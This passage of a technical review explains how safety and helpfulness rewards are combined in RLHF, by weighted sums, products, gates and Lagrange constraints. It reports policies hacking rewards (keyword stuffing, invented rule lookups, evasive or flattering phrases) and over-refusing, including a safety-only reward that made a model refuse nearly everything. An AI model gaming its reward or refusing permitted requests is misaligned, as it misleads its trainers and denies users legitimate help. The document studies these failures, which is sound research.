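The researchers repeated the training with smaller graders. The next table shows how accurately each grader judged the propositions and how often the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
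| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Policies trained with the smaller graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless requests. This is consistent with the weak graders' ranking errors, which were mostly on prompts that the policy should have answered. Mu and colleagues think the small graders mainly encouraged refusal. Anthropic's early policies were similarly overcautious. A weak rule component can still enforce the easy parts of a safety policy even if it fails on the parts that require judgment.

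Another experiment dropped the reward model's score on safety-related prompts and left only the rules. F1 on the automated evaluation fell from 94.1 to 92.7, and over-refusals rose slightly. The rules evidently accounted for most of the performance on these prompts. However, the evaluation checked only whether the policy refused and whether it produced disallowed content. It didn't measure the quality of the answers, which the reward model was mainly there to judge.

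The fine-tuning examples also contributed to the improvement. A policy trained on the ideal responses without the rule score reached an F1 of 92.3, compared with 89.9 for the helpful-only policy and 94.1 for the full method. About half of the improvement was therefore possible without using the rules as a reward.

### Two limits of the comparison

The automated evaluation used the same propositions as the training, so it might have missed a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The researchers used new prompts and turned the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no labels, but neither step removes the grader's consistent errors.

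In addition to the human evaluation, Mu and colleagues tested for exploitation of the training rules on 790 prompts from real conversations that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. A policy that exploited the rules should do unusually well when those rules grade it and worse under other graders. The responses were graded with the training rules, Mu and colleagues' own moderation model and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The rule-based policy trailed the policy trained on human safety data by 3.8, 3.1 and 3.6 points respectively. Its relative performance was no better under the training rules than under the other graders, which is good evidence against large-scale exploitation in these runs.

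The second limit concerns the human-data policy, which in its first version refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the annotators' data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so refusals won about three times as often as they lost in the reward model's training data. Safety comparisons made up just 1% of that data, but the imbalance was enough to give refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers added refusals as bad examples, retrained the reward model, and used the repaired version in all their comparisons.

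Repairing the baseline made the comparison fairer, but the 5.4-point gap in F1 depends partly on how much work went into each side. The researchers tuned the grader's prompts over several rounds, and another round of repairs to the human data might have reduced over-refusal further. The episode does support their practical argument, because they discovered the imbalance only after a full training run, whereas a rule that penalises refusing safe prompts applies as soon as the policy refuses one.

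### When preference outweighs the rules

The formula also implies a limit on what the rules can prevent, though this is an inference, and Mu and colleagues do not report a case of it. Every feature in the rule score is a probability between 0 and 1, so the rule scores of two responses can differ by at most the sum of the weights' absolute values. A reward model's score usually has no such bound. If the reward model scores a violating response far enough above a compliant one, the violating response gets the higher total reward, even when the grader gives the violation a probability of 1. In the invented example, the short refusal scores 5 points higher than the bomb instructions on the rules. If the reward model scored the instructions 6 points above the refusal instead of 1.5, the instructions would get the higher total reward.

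Fitting the weights does not rule this out. The hinge loss requires a lead of only one point, and only on the responses in the fitting data, which a language model wrote on request. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with a high total reward, and it may find some that the reward model overrates far more than any in that data. The KL penalty makes such responses harder to reach, and the results include few unsafe responses, which suggests that these overrated responses were rare here.

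The relative size of the scores strongly affects whether the policy follows the rules about style. In one experiment, the researchers set the weights for the five classes by hand, from 1 for "ideal" down to −1 for "disallowed". After training, only 2.9% of responses to requests that called for a hard refusal had the ideal style, because the policy lost little reward by ignoring the style rules. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and the fitted weights reached 76.7%. Making the weights large has a drawback, however, because the hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than the fitted ones.

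A developer can avoid the problem by not adding an unbounded score. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a response to an open-ended safety prompt one of three rewards: −1 if it is unsafe, 1.25 if it is safe, and 2.5 if it is safe and friendly, for example because it suggests a legal alternative. A response judged unsafe gets −1 however friendly it is. But the judge is the policy model itself, prompted separately on ten kinds of harm, so it may miss the same harms when judging as when responding. OpenAI's safe-completions training also avoids simply adding the scores.

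### Weighting rules by reliability

Some rules are harder to apply consistently than others, so they may not all deserve equal weight. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules. They then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is higher when the ratings are spread more evenly over the scale. Ratings on high-entropy rules were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy.

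They therefore set each rule's weight in proportion to exp(−entropy / 2), so a rule whose entropy is one unit higher than another's gets about 61% of the other's weight. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of responses, this raised accuracy from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where the model should decline to answer. Accuracy on that task rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. When the model should answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous, accuracy rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%.

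Entropy is an imperfect measure of reliability because a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it cannot rank responses. The correlation also comes from only ten rules. The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a policy on it, so they did not test whether the weighting would resist reward hacking. *SAVeR² (2026)* did train policies, and equal weights on three added components of a safety reward gave the best results on two safety benchmarks. Written scoring guidelines also brought the grader's scores closer to those of human annotators, so improving the ratings may matter as much as reweighting them.

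### Invented lookups

A model can also consult the rules while it reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave models a tool for looking up entries in a safety document, and trained them with a reward in five parts:

reward = H × F × (S + C − L)

- S is the safety score, worth up to 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless prompts that look sensitive
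- C adds 1 for answering a prompt of the second kind
- L takes off 0.4 for each faulty lookup
- F penalises formatting errors
- H sets the whole reward to zero if the model has invented a lookup

The researchers added H because, before reinforcement learning began, the models sometimes made up safety rules and continued as if they had retrieved them. Without H, a response with made-up rules could still have earned full marks for a correct final answer, and training might have made this behavior more common.

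To discourage unnecessary lookups, they also tried a penalty of 0.1 for consulting the rules on sensitive but harmless prompts. Within 50 training steps the model had stopped consulting the rules on those prompts altogether, which they did not want. Such a small penalty may have had so much influence because of GRPO. When the responses to a prompt are otherwise equally good, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation.

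For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the average safety score from 96.0% to 98.9% and cut over-refusal from 16.3% to 6.0%. The final version used a modified GRPO that gives more weight to the rarer choice among the responses to a prompt, whether that is looking up rules or answering directly. These results have the same weakness as OpenAI's automated evaluation, because the same guard model supplied the safety and compliance rewards and graded the benchmarks.

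### Keyword rules

Keyword rules take even less compute and need no language model as grader. A matching word does not prove that a response is right, though these rules may look as objective as a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested keyword rules on models that answer questions about images, some of them harmful. The simplest reward depended mainly on whether the model refused and how risky the prompt was. A second version added credit for sharing words with a reference answer. A third also gave credit for naming objects from a list of what the image contained, and penalised words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. A much larger model then judged how many responses showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals and generic templates.

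| Model size (parameters) | Refusal only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Answer keywords reduced hacking at every size, but adding image keywords increased it again, probably because of the image rule's formula. The lists had 19 entries on average, yet naming one object earned about 0.17 points and naming four earned about 0.34. A policy could collect these points by mentioning a few objects without using the image to answer the question. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to such superficial mentions.

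The increases are small, between 2.2 and 3.4 points on a test set of 320 prompts, so none is conclusive alone, but the finding is more credible because all four models moved in the same direction. The researchers also tried using a vision-language model to judge whether a response fitted the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That test used questions about charts, so the difference in task could account for some of the contrast with the keyword results.

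## Adding, multiplying and gating the scores

Yao and colleagues' rule for image keywords was easy to exploit because the reward added the rule's points to the other scores. Aggregation rules differ mainly in what a policy can gain by raising one component's score without making the response better.

### Four rules and one example

For a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, the main rules are:

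- weighted sum: w₁h + w₂s
- product: h × s
- minimum: the smaller of h and s
- gate: h if s reaches a threshold, and otherwise 0

The weighted sum is the usual choice, even in training aimed at safety. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), for example, adds weighted rewards for attention to the image, helpfulness, format and the particular task. The product, minimum and gate instead work like a logical AND, giving a high reward only if the response does well on both components.

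The table shows three possible responses to a request whose full answer would be dangerous. Both weights in the sum are 1, and the gate opens at a safety score of 0.5.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

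All four rules rank the safe partial answer first. Suppose the policy then finds a style of writing that the helpfulness model overrates, and the unsafe answer's helpfulness score doubles to 1.8. Its sum rises to 1.9, so it beats the partial answer. It still loses under the other three rules, because its product is 0.18, its minimum stays at 0.1 and the gate gives it nothing.

If the style instead causes the safety model to overrate the unsafe answer at 0.95, that answer wins under every rule. Its sum is 1.85, its product is 0.86, and the minimum and the gate both give it 0.9.

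The next table shows how high one score must go for the unsafe answer to win if the other score stays the same.

| Rule | Helpfulness score needed | Safety score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | above 1.4 | above 0.6 |
| Product | above 5.4 | above 0.6 |
| Minimum | no score is enough | above 0.6 |
| Gate | no score is enough | 0.5 |

A conjunction stops one score from buying out another, but it still depends on the grader that the policy is fooling. In this example, the product and the minimum are no harder to beat through the safety model than the sum is. (They agree on exactly 0.6 only because of the numbers chosen.)

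Capping the scores can provide some of the protection. If helpfulness could not exceed 1, the unsafe answer's sum could not exceed 1.1, and the partial answer would still win. But this depends on the weights. If helpfulness counted 2.5 times as much as safety, raising the unsafe answer's helpfulness from 0.9 to 1.0 would make it win by 2.6 to 2.4.

The product and the minimum also treat the two objectives alike, so a dangerous answer and a useless refusal get almost the same reward. Most developers would consider the dangerous answer much worse, and if they use these rules, they have to build that difference into the scores.

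No rule for combining scores can help with a fault that none of the scores measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run in which a strong grader checked responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

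### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI multiplies the scores in safe-completions, the safety training it introduced with GPT-5. Its earlier model o3 had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made it sensitive to wording. When a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic compound as if it were an engineering problem, o3 gave a full specification, but it refused when the request for the same details began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

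Safe-completion training scores the response instead. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows the content policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation falls in between. If a full answer would have a safety score of 0.2, even perfect helpfulness gives it a reward of only 0.2. A safe response that offers general guidance and has a helpfulness score of 0.5 would get 0.5.

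OpenAI tested this with two models, one given refusal training and the other the same amount of safe-completion training. Their architecture and other training data were the same. Three to five human reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and reviewers did the same for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The last column shows how often reviewers found a model's response more helpful than its counterpart's. The remaining pairs were ties.

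| Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled test, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled test and by half from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled test is better evidence. The reviewers used their own judgment without seeing OpenAI's content policy, so the model probably had not just learned to score well with its training graders.

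OpenAI also used automated graders on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled test, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures were less severe. On malicious prompts overall, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of this increase comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets 1 and a response that explains the dangers gets 2, so a model scores higher if it learns to add explanations.

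On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. Graders considered 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses to these prompts moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are better evidence for safe-completion training as a whole than for multiplying the scores. The two models in the controlled test differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their rewards, and OpenAI did not report a version that added the same two scores.

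### A reward that penalises refusals

A model rewarded only for safety can easily get a perfect score by refusing everything. The Qwen team at Alibaba demonstrated this in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces models that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team used one of them to grade Qwen3-4B, a small language model, while training it on harmful prompts. The safety-only reward was 1 if the grader labelled both Qwen3-4B's reasoning and its response safe, and 0 otherwise.

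The team compared this with a hybrid reward. If W is the score from a separate helpfulness model, the hybrid reward is:

- min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the response is unsafe
- min(−5, W) if the response is a refusal
- W otherwise

An unsafe response therefore gets at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, however high the helpfulness model scores them. As long as W stays above −5, a safe answer ranks above a refusal, and a refusal ranks above an unsafe response. The formula does not guarantee this order for lower values of W. For example, a refusal with a W of −12 would keep that score and rank below an unsafe response at −10.

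The table gives results with and without written reasoning before the answer. WildGuard, a safety classifier, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, judged safety, and neither was used in training. Arena-Hard tests general response quality. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
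| No reasoning, safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Reasoning, safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

The safety-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe by making it refuse nearly everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, the model refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts.

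With the hybrid reward, safety as measured by WildGuard rose from about 60% to over 97%, and the model refused less often than before training. The larger judge also showed a large improvement, but without reasoning it rated 13.5% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe, compared with 1.9% for WildGuard. WildGuard is the same kind of classifier as the training grader and may make some of the same mistakes. The two judges' ratings had also differed on the original model, though, so the gap does not prove that the policy had learned to exploit its grader's mistakes.

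Some of the hybrid model's other abilities declined. In reasoning mode, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 65.6% to 63.5%.

### Gates and vetoes

The Qwen team's limits on unsafe responses and Llama 2's safety threshold both work like gates. Developers can also use correctness as the gate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes Trust-Anchored Gating, which gives credit for extras such as brevity only if the response satisfies the main reward.

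Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on a small budget, describes a gate that opens gradually. A model with 4 billion parameters was learning to answer questions by searching for evidence. Its reward added points for good habits, such as basing answers on sources, to a score for correctness. The total reward rose, but exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the formula to

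reward = F + g × (points for good habits), where g = F × σ(F)

Here F is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the correct one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The hacking stopped after this change. In practice, a gradual gate helps because the model still gets a small reward for good habits when its answer is nearly correct. Verma prefers a gradual gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, though PPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward.

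A veto is a gate that closes only when a grader detects a known exploit. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole score by zero if the policy breaks any rule against hacking. This is safe only if the score is never negative, because raising a negative score to zero would reward the exploit. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem by cancelling the preference reward only when it is positive. Avoiding the exploit adds no reward, so the veto does not give the policy another score to maximize.

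More complicated gates can have unintended gaps. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a model to commit to a plan before answering a possibly harmful request. The base reward is 2 if the plan is correct and the answer is safe, −2 if the plan is correct but the answer is unsafe, and −0.5 if the answer is safe but the plan is wrong. The −0.5 is meant to stop a model from refusing everything without recognising the threat. But a wrong plan followed by an unsafe answer gets 0, so when the plan is wrong, the base reward favours an unsafe answer over a safe one. The full reward adds separate terms for safety and other qualities, which must be large enough to reverse that preference.

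The condition can also come from an auditor, a learned model that looks for hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), the auditor reduces the reward of suspicious responses. Among responses with high scores, the original reward model rated exploits and genuine answers almost equally. After gating, genuine answers kept 78–82% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%. The auditor did not need to be perfect, but making the gate too strict began to suppress genuine answers.

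### A sum that acts like a logical AND

Developers cannot simply multiply the scores of ordinary reward models, because these can be negative and two negative scores have a positive product. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by transforming each score before adding them:

transformed score = ln σ(score − reference score)

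The reference score belongs to a response that is good enough, and a response counts as "good" on an objective if a person would prefer it to that reference. Reward models learn to represent log odds of preference, so σ(score − reference score) is the probability that the response is good. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers inside them:

ln p₁ + ln p₂ = ln(p₁ × p₂)

The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both objectives, if the two judgments are independent for any given prompt and response.

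For example, suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Each response's raw scores add up to about 4.4 points above the references, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training on the transformed sum would make the balanced response about 1.8 times as likely as the other, if the starting model gave them equal probability.

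Independence is a strong assumption, but it makes little difference here. However the judgments are related, the chance of being good on both objectives is between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the other.

The transformation also limits what a policy can gain from one inflated score. Raising a response's chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A response that matches the reference has a transformed score of ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and no response can score above 0. Well below the reference, the transformed score falls almost as fast as the raw score. A response six points below the harmlessness reference gets about −6 for harmlessness, and even a perfect helpfulness score cannot raise its total above that. In a plain sum with an unbounded preference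 score, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a high enough preference score can outweigh a low rule-based score.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. They used a larger reward model, which the policy had not trained against, to measure how often responses scored above the starting model's median on both objectives.

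The transformed sum did better than the plain sum no matter how far the policy had drifted from its starting model. There is little reward hacking while the policy is close to that model, so the early advantage probably came from the AND effect. With more drift, results under the plain sum got worse and the gap widened. The transformed sum also produced more balanced pairs of scores. In separate runs with a single reward, the transformation reduced the familiar shortcuts of answering in lists and telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

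Wang and colleagues found that subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid step made no difference, as theory predicts for a constant shift in the scores. Using the log-sigmoid step without a suitable reference for each prompt made results worse. If the reference is too low, the policy soon has nothing left to gain, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. The larger reward model used for evaluation learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share their errors.

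### Transformations from utility theory

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of plain sums in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They argue that very low scores should count for more, and further gains on already satisfactory scores should count for less. Economists make similar assumptions about consumption, known as the Inada conditions. For example, more bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, and the first bit matters enormously to someone who has none.

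Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty β for scores below it and a number γ that controls how quickly the benefit of higher scores diminishes:

- if the score r is above τ: ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- if r is at or below τ: β × (r − τ)

The best results came from τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, with the transformation applied only to harmlessness scores. A harmlessness score of 3 then becomes about 1.4, while a score of −3 becomes −6. A response with a helpfulness score of 4 and a harmlessness score of −3 has a plain sum of 1, as does a response with scores of 1 and 0. After the transformation, the first response totals −2 and the second still totals 1.

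This still doesn't require a response to be both helpful and safe. The helpfulness score remains untransformed and has no upper limit, so a policy can offset each point of harm with two points of helpfulness instead of one. In the worked example of a fooled helpfulness model, the attack would need twice as much helpfulness to offset the same harm, but it would still be possible.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the transformed scores and had a language model compare its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Gemma 2B won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties, and 52% of the helpfulness ones. Since 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about a third of the total and lost about a tenth.

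The extra penalty for harmful responses seems to account for most of the benefit. Removing the diminishing returns but keeping that penalty lowered the harmlessness win rate to 65% and raised the helpfulness win rate to 60%. Removing the penalty but keeping the diminishing returns led the policy to dodge questions, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%.

When Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness score instead, the results were also very sensitive to the settings. In one pair of validation runs, raising the threshold from −3 to 0 increased the helpfulness win rate from 13% to 62% and lowered the harmlessness win rate from 79% to 49%. They describe reward hacking as a significant challenge, because models used evasive statements to look harmless and smiley faces or "I hope this helps!" to look helpful. A developer would need to retune the transformation for a larger model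 or different reward models.

### The same criteria under different rules

Most of these experiments changed both the scores and how they were combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) better isolates the effect of the aggregation rule by training models on medical questions with the same written criteria but several ways of turning them into a reward.

The usual method adds the points for each criterion. Before training, the researchers found a flaw in this method by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. When the researchers grouped the criteria and gave credit only if a response met every criterion in a group, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

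The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
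| Same criteria in groups, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all required | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of that loss, while shortening the answers or changing the weights recovered almost none. Since the wording, data and algorithm stayed the same, this is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the loss.

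Partial credit within each group worked about as well as a strict AND, and so did having the judge give one overall score. Under all of these methods, an easy criterion no longer earns a fixed number of points by itself. None of them brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The group scores were still added together, and answers remained about three times as long as before training because extra material still earned points.

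### When almost every response fails

A reward that requires several conditions at once is harder to learn from. Suppose a response earns a reward only if it meets five requirements, and the policy meets each of them half the time, independently. On average, one response in 32 will succeed. If GRPO samples eight responses per prompt, about 78% of the groups will contain no success. Every response in such a group gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With only one requirement, fewer than 1% of groups would have the same reward for every response.

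*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, with rewards of 0 or 1, only prompts with both successes and failures provide a useful signal. In the medical experiment, combining all the criteria into a single group left about two thirds of the sampled groups with identical rewards, and so with no useful signal. Appropriateness was 36.9, as good as with several groups of criteria, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

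The same problem affects a product or a gate if one component is almost always near zero. If nearly every response is unsafe, multiplying by safety removes most of the reward for being helpful. Verma warns that a correctness gate will block everything on a task the model almost always fails, and suggests fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. To deal with this problem, the Qwen team sampled eight responses to each prompt before training and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

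Another drawback of the minimum is that improving any score except the lowest doesn't raise the reward. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, uses the geometric mean as a smoother substitute. With two scores, this is the square root of their product, so a low score sharply reduces the reward, but improving either score still raises it unless the other is zero.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, deals with zeros by raising very low scores to a small positive floor before taking a weighted geometric mean. The floor preserves some training signal, but it also lets a policy trade one objective for another again. With equal weights and a floor of 0.01, a response that scores 0 on one objective and 1 on the other gets a reward of 0.1, the same as a response that scores 0.1 on both.

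## Setting a threshold for each component

In constrained training, developers set thresholds instead of deciding before training how the components trade off, as they do with a weighted sum, a product or a gate. The policy maximises one quantity, such as helpfulness, while the averages of the others have to stay above or below set levels. The algorithm adjusts the weights during training to keep those averages within their limits.

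RLHF already had one constraint of this kind, on KL divergence. Developers who use PPO commonly raise the weight of the KL penalty when the policy drifts past a target, and lower it when the policy is closer. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that this weight behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, and they give each component of the reward its own multiplier.

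### How a multiplier changes the reward

Suppose a cost model scores how harmful each response is, and developers want the most helpful policy whose average cost does not exceed a limit:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The usual method turns this into a single reward in which cost has a variable weight μ, the Lagrange multiplier:

reward = helpfulness − μ × (cost − limit)

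After each update of the policy, the algorithm also updates the multiplier:

new μ = μ + step size × (average cost − limit), or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose the policy can answer a risky request in two ways. A full answer is unsafe, with a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of 2. A cautious answer has a helpfulness score of 2 and a cost of −1. The limit is 0, the step size is 0.2 and μ starts at 0. The shares of full answers in the table are invented.

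| Step | μ | Reward, full answer | Reward, cautious answer | Full answers given | Average cost | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 70% | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.56 | 2.22 | 80% | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 20% | −0.4 | 0.52 |

In the first two steps, the full answer gets a higher reward, so the policy gives it more often and the average cost rises. By the third step, μ is large enough that the full answer gets a lower reward. But the average cost is still above the limit, so μ keeps rising until the fourth step, when it starts to fall.

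At any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum, but the weight can adjust in response to some kinds of reward hacking. If the policy finds a style that the helpfulness model overrates, unsafe answers become more rewarding and the average cost rises. A fixed weight would leave the cost there, whereas a multiplier rises until the average is back at the limit. This doesn't work if the style makes the cost model underestimate the cost, because the measured cost then falls and the multiplier falls with it.

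### Finding the point where a score stops tracking quality

A safety constraint sets a minimum standard that a policy is free to exceed. Moskovitz and colleagues wanted thresholds for nearly the opposite reason, to keep the policy from pushing a component's score too high. They call the score beyond which further increases make responses worse the component's proxy point, and the policy should reach that point without going past it.

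They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. The reward had two components:

- METEOR, a formula that compares a response's words, synonyms and phrasing with those of the real next line
- an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier puts the response in the same category as the real line (a question, for example) and 0 if it does not

The researchers replaced human ratings with the average of six other automatic measures. Three measured overlap with the real line, and three measured variety and length. The researchers chose measures that would eventually get worse if either component were optimized too far, and say they did not mean them as a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore tests the mechanism but provides little evidence about what people would like.

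Running PPO on one component at a time, without a KL penalty, revealed the proxy points. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, and its peak gave the proxy point for that component alone.

But raising one component can also change the other. The researchers pooled the data from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both components. The surface peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which differed from the two separate peaks. They concluded that correlation between components moves the proxy points. Training with the joint thresholds also gave better results than with the separate ones.

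This is good evidence that thresholds found separately can be wrong. It is weaker evidence that correlation is the cause, because the researchers studied only one pair of components and did not vary how strongly the two were correlated. If correlation is the cause, a developer who adds a third reward model may have to find all the thresholds again.

### Caps, floors and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues compared several ways of using the thresholds.

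| Method | What the policy maximises | Role of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the scores, with a KL penalty | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the scores to the thresholds, with fixed weights | Targets |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Floors |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | Caps |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exact targets |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the best evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers spent ten preliminary runs on tuning the fixed weights for each of PPO and PPO-SAT, and ten on finding the thresholds. They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the planned length, and ξ-PPO was more stable. Weights tuned for one length of training can be wrong for a longer one, because a fixed weight keeps pushing its component up.

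All-PPO, the only method that simply caps the scores, kept both scores below their caps but did worse than the other two constrained methods. The researchers attribute its worse performance to unstable training, since the objective pushes the scores up while the constraints hold them down.

Floors prevented overoptimization better than caps because μ-PPO's main objective is to stay close to the starting model. Once the scores reach their floors, training no longer rewards raising them. The intent score still drifted past its proxy point. ξ-PPO can correct this because its multipliers can become negative, which penalizes a component that has gone too high.

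The results also depended on where the researchers set the thresholds. Lowering them by 10% made the policy improve faster early on but level off at a lower evaluation score. With thresholds 10% higher, the policy optimized both scores past the useful range and ended up worse.

Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute with a large model, so the researchers also tried to find the thresholds during a single run. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which here keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It measures the policy's quality at each pair, then replaces the worst with a new pair, usually on the far side of the other two. ξ-PPO moves the policy to each new pair in turn. The search performed well and took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one.

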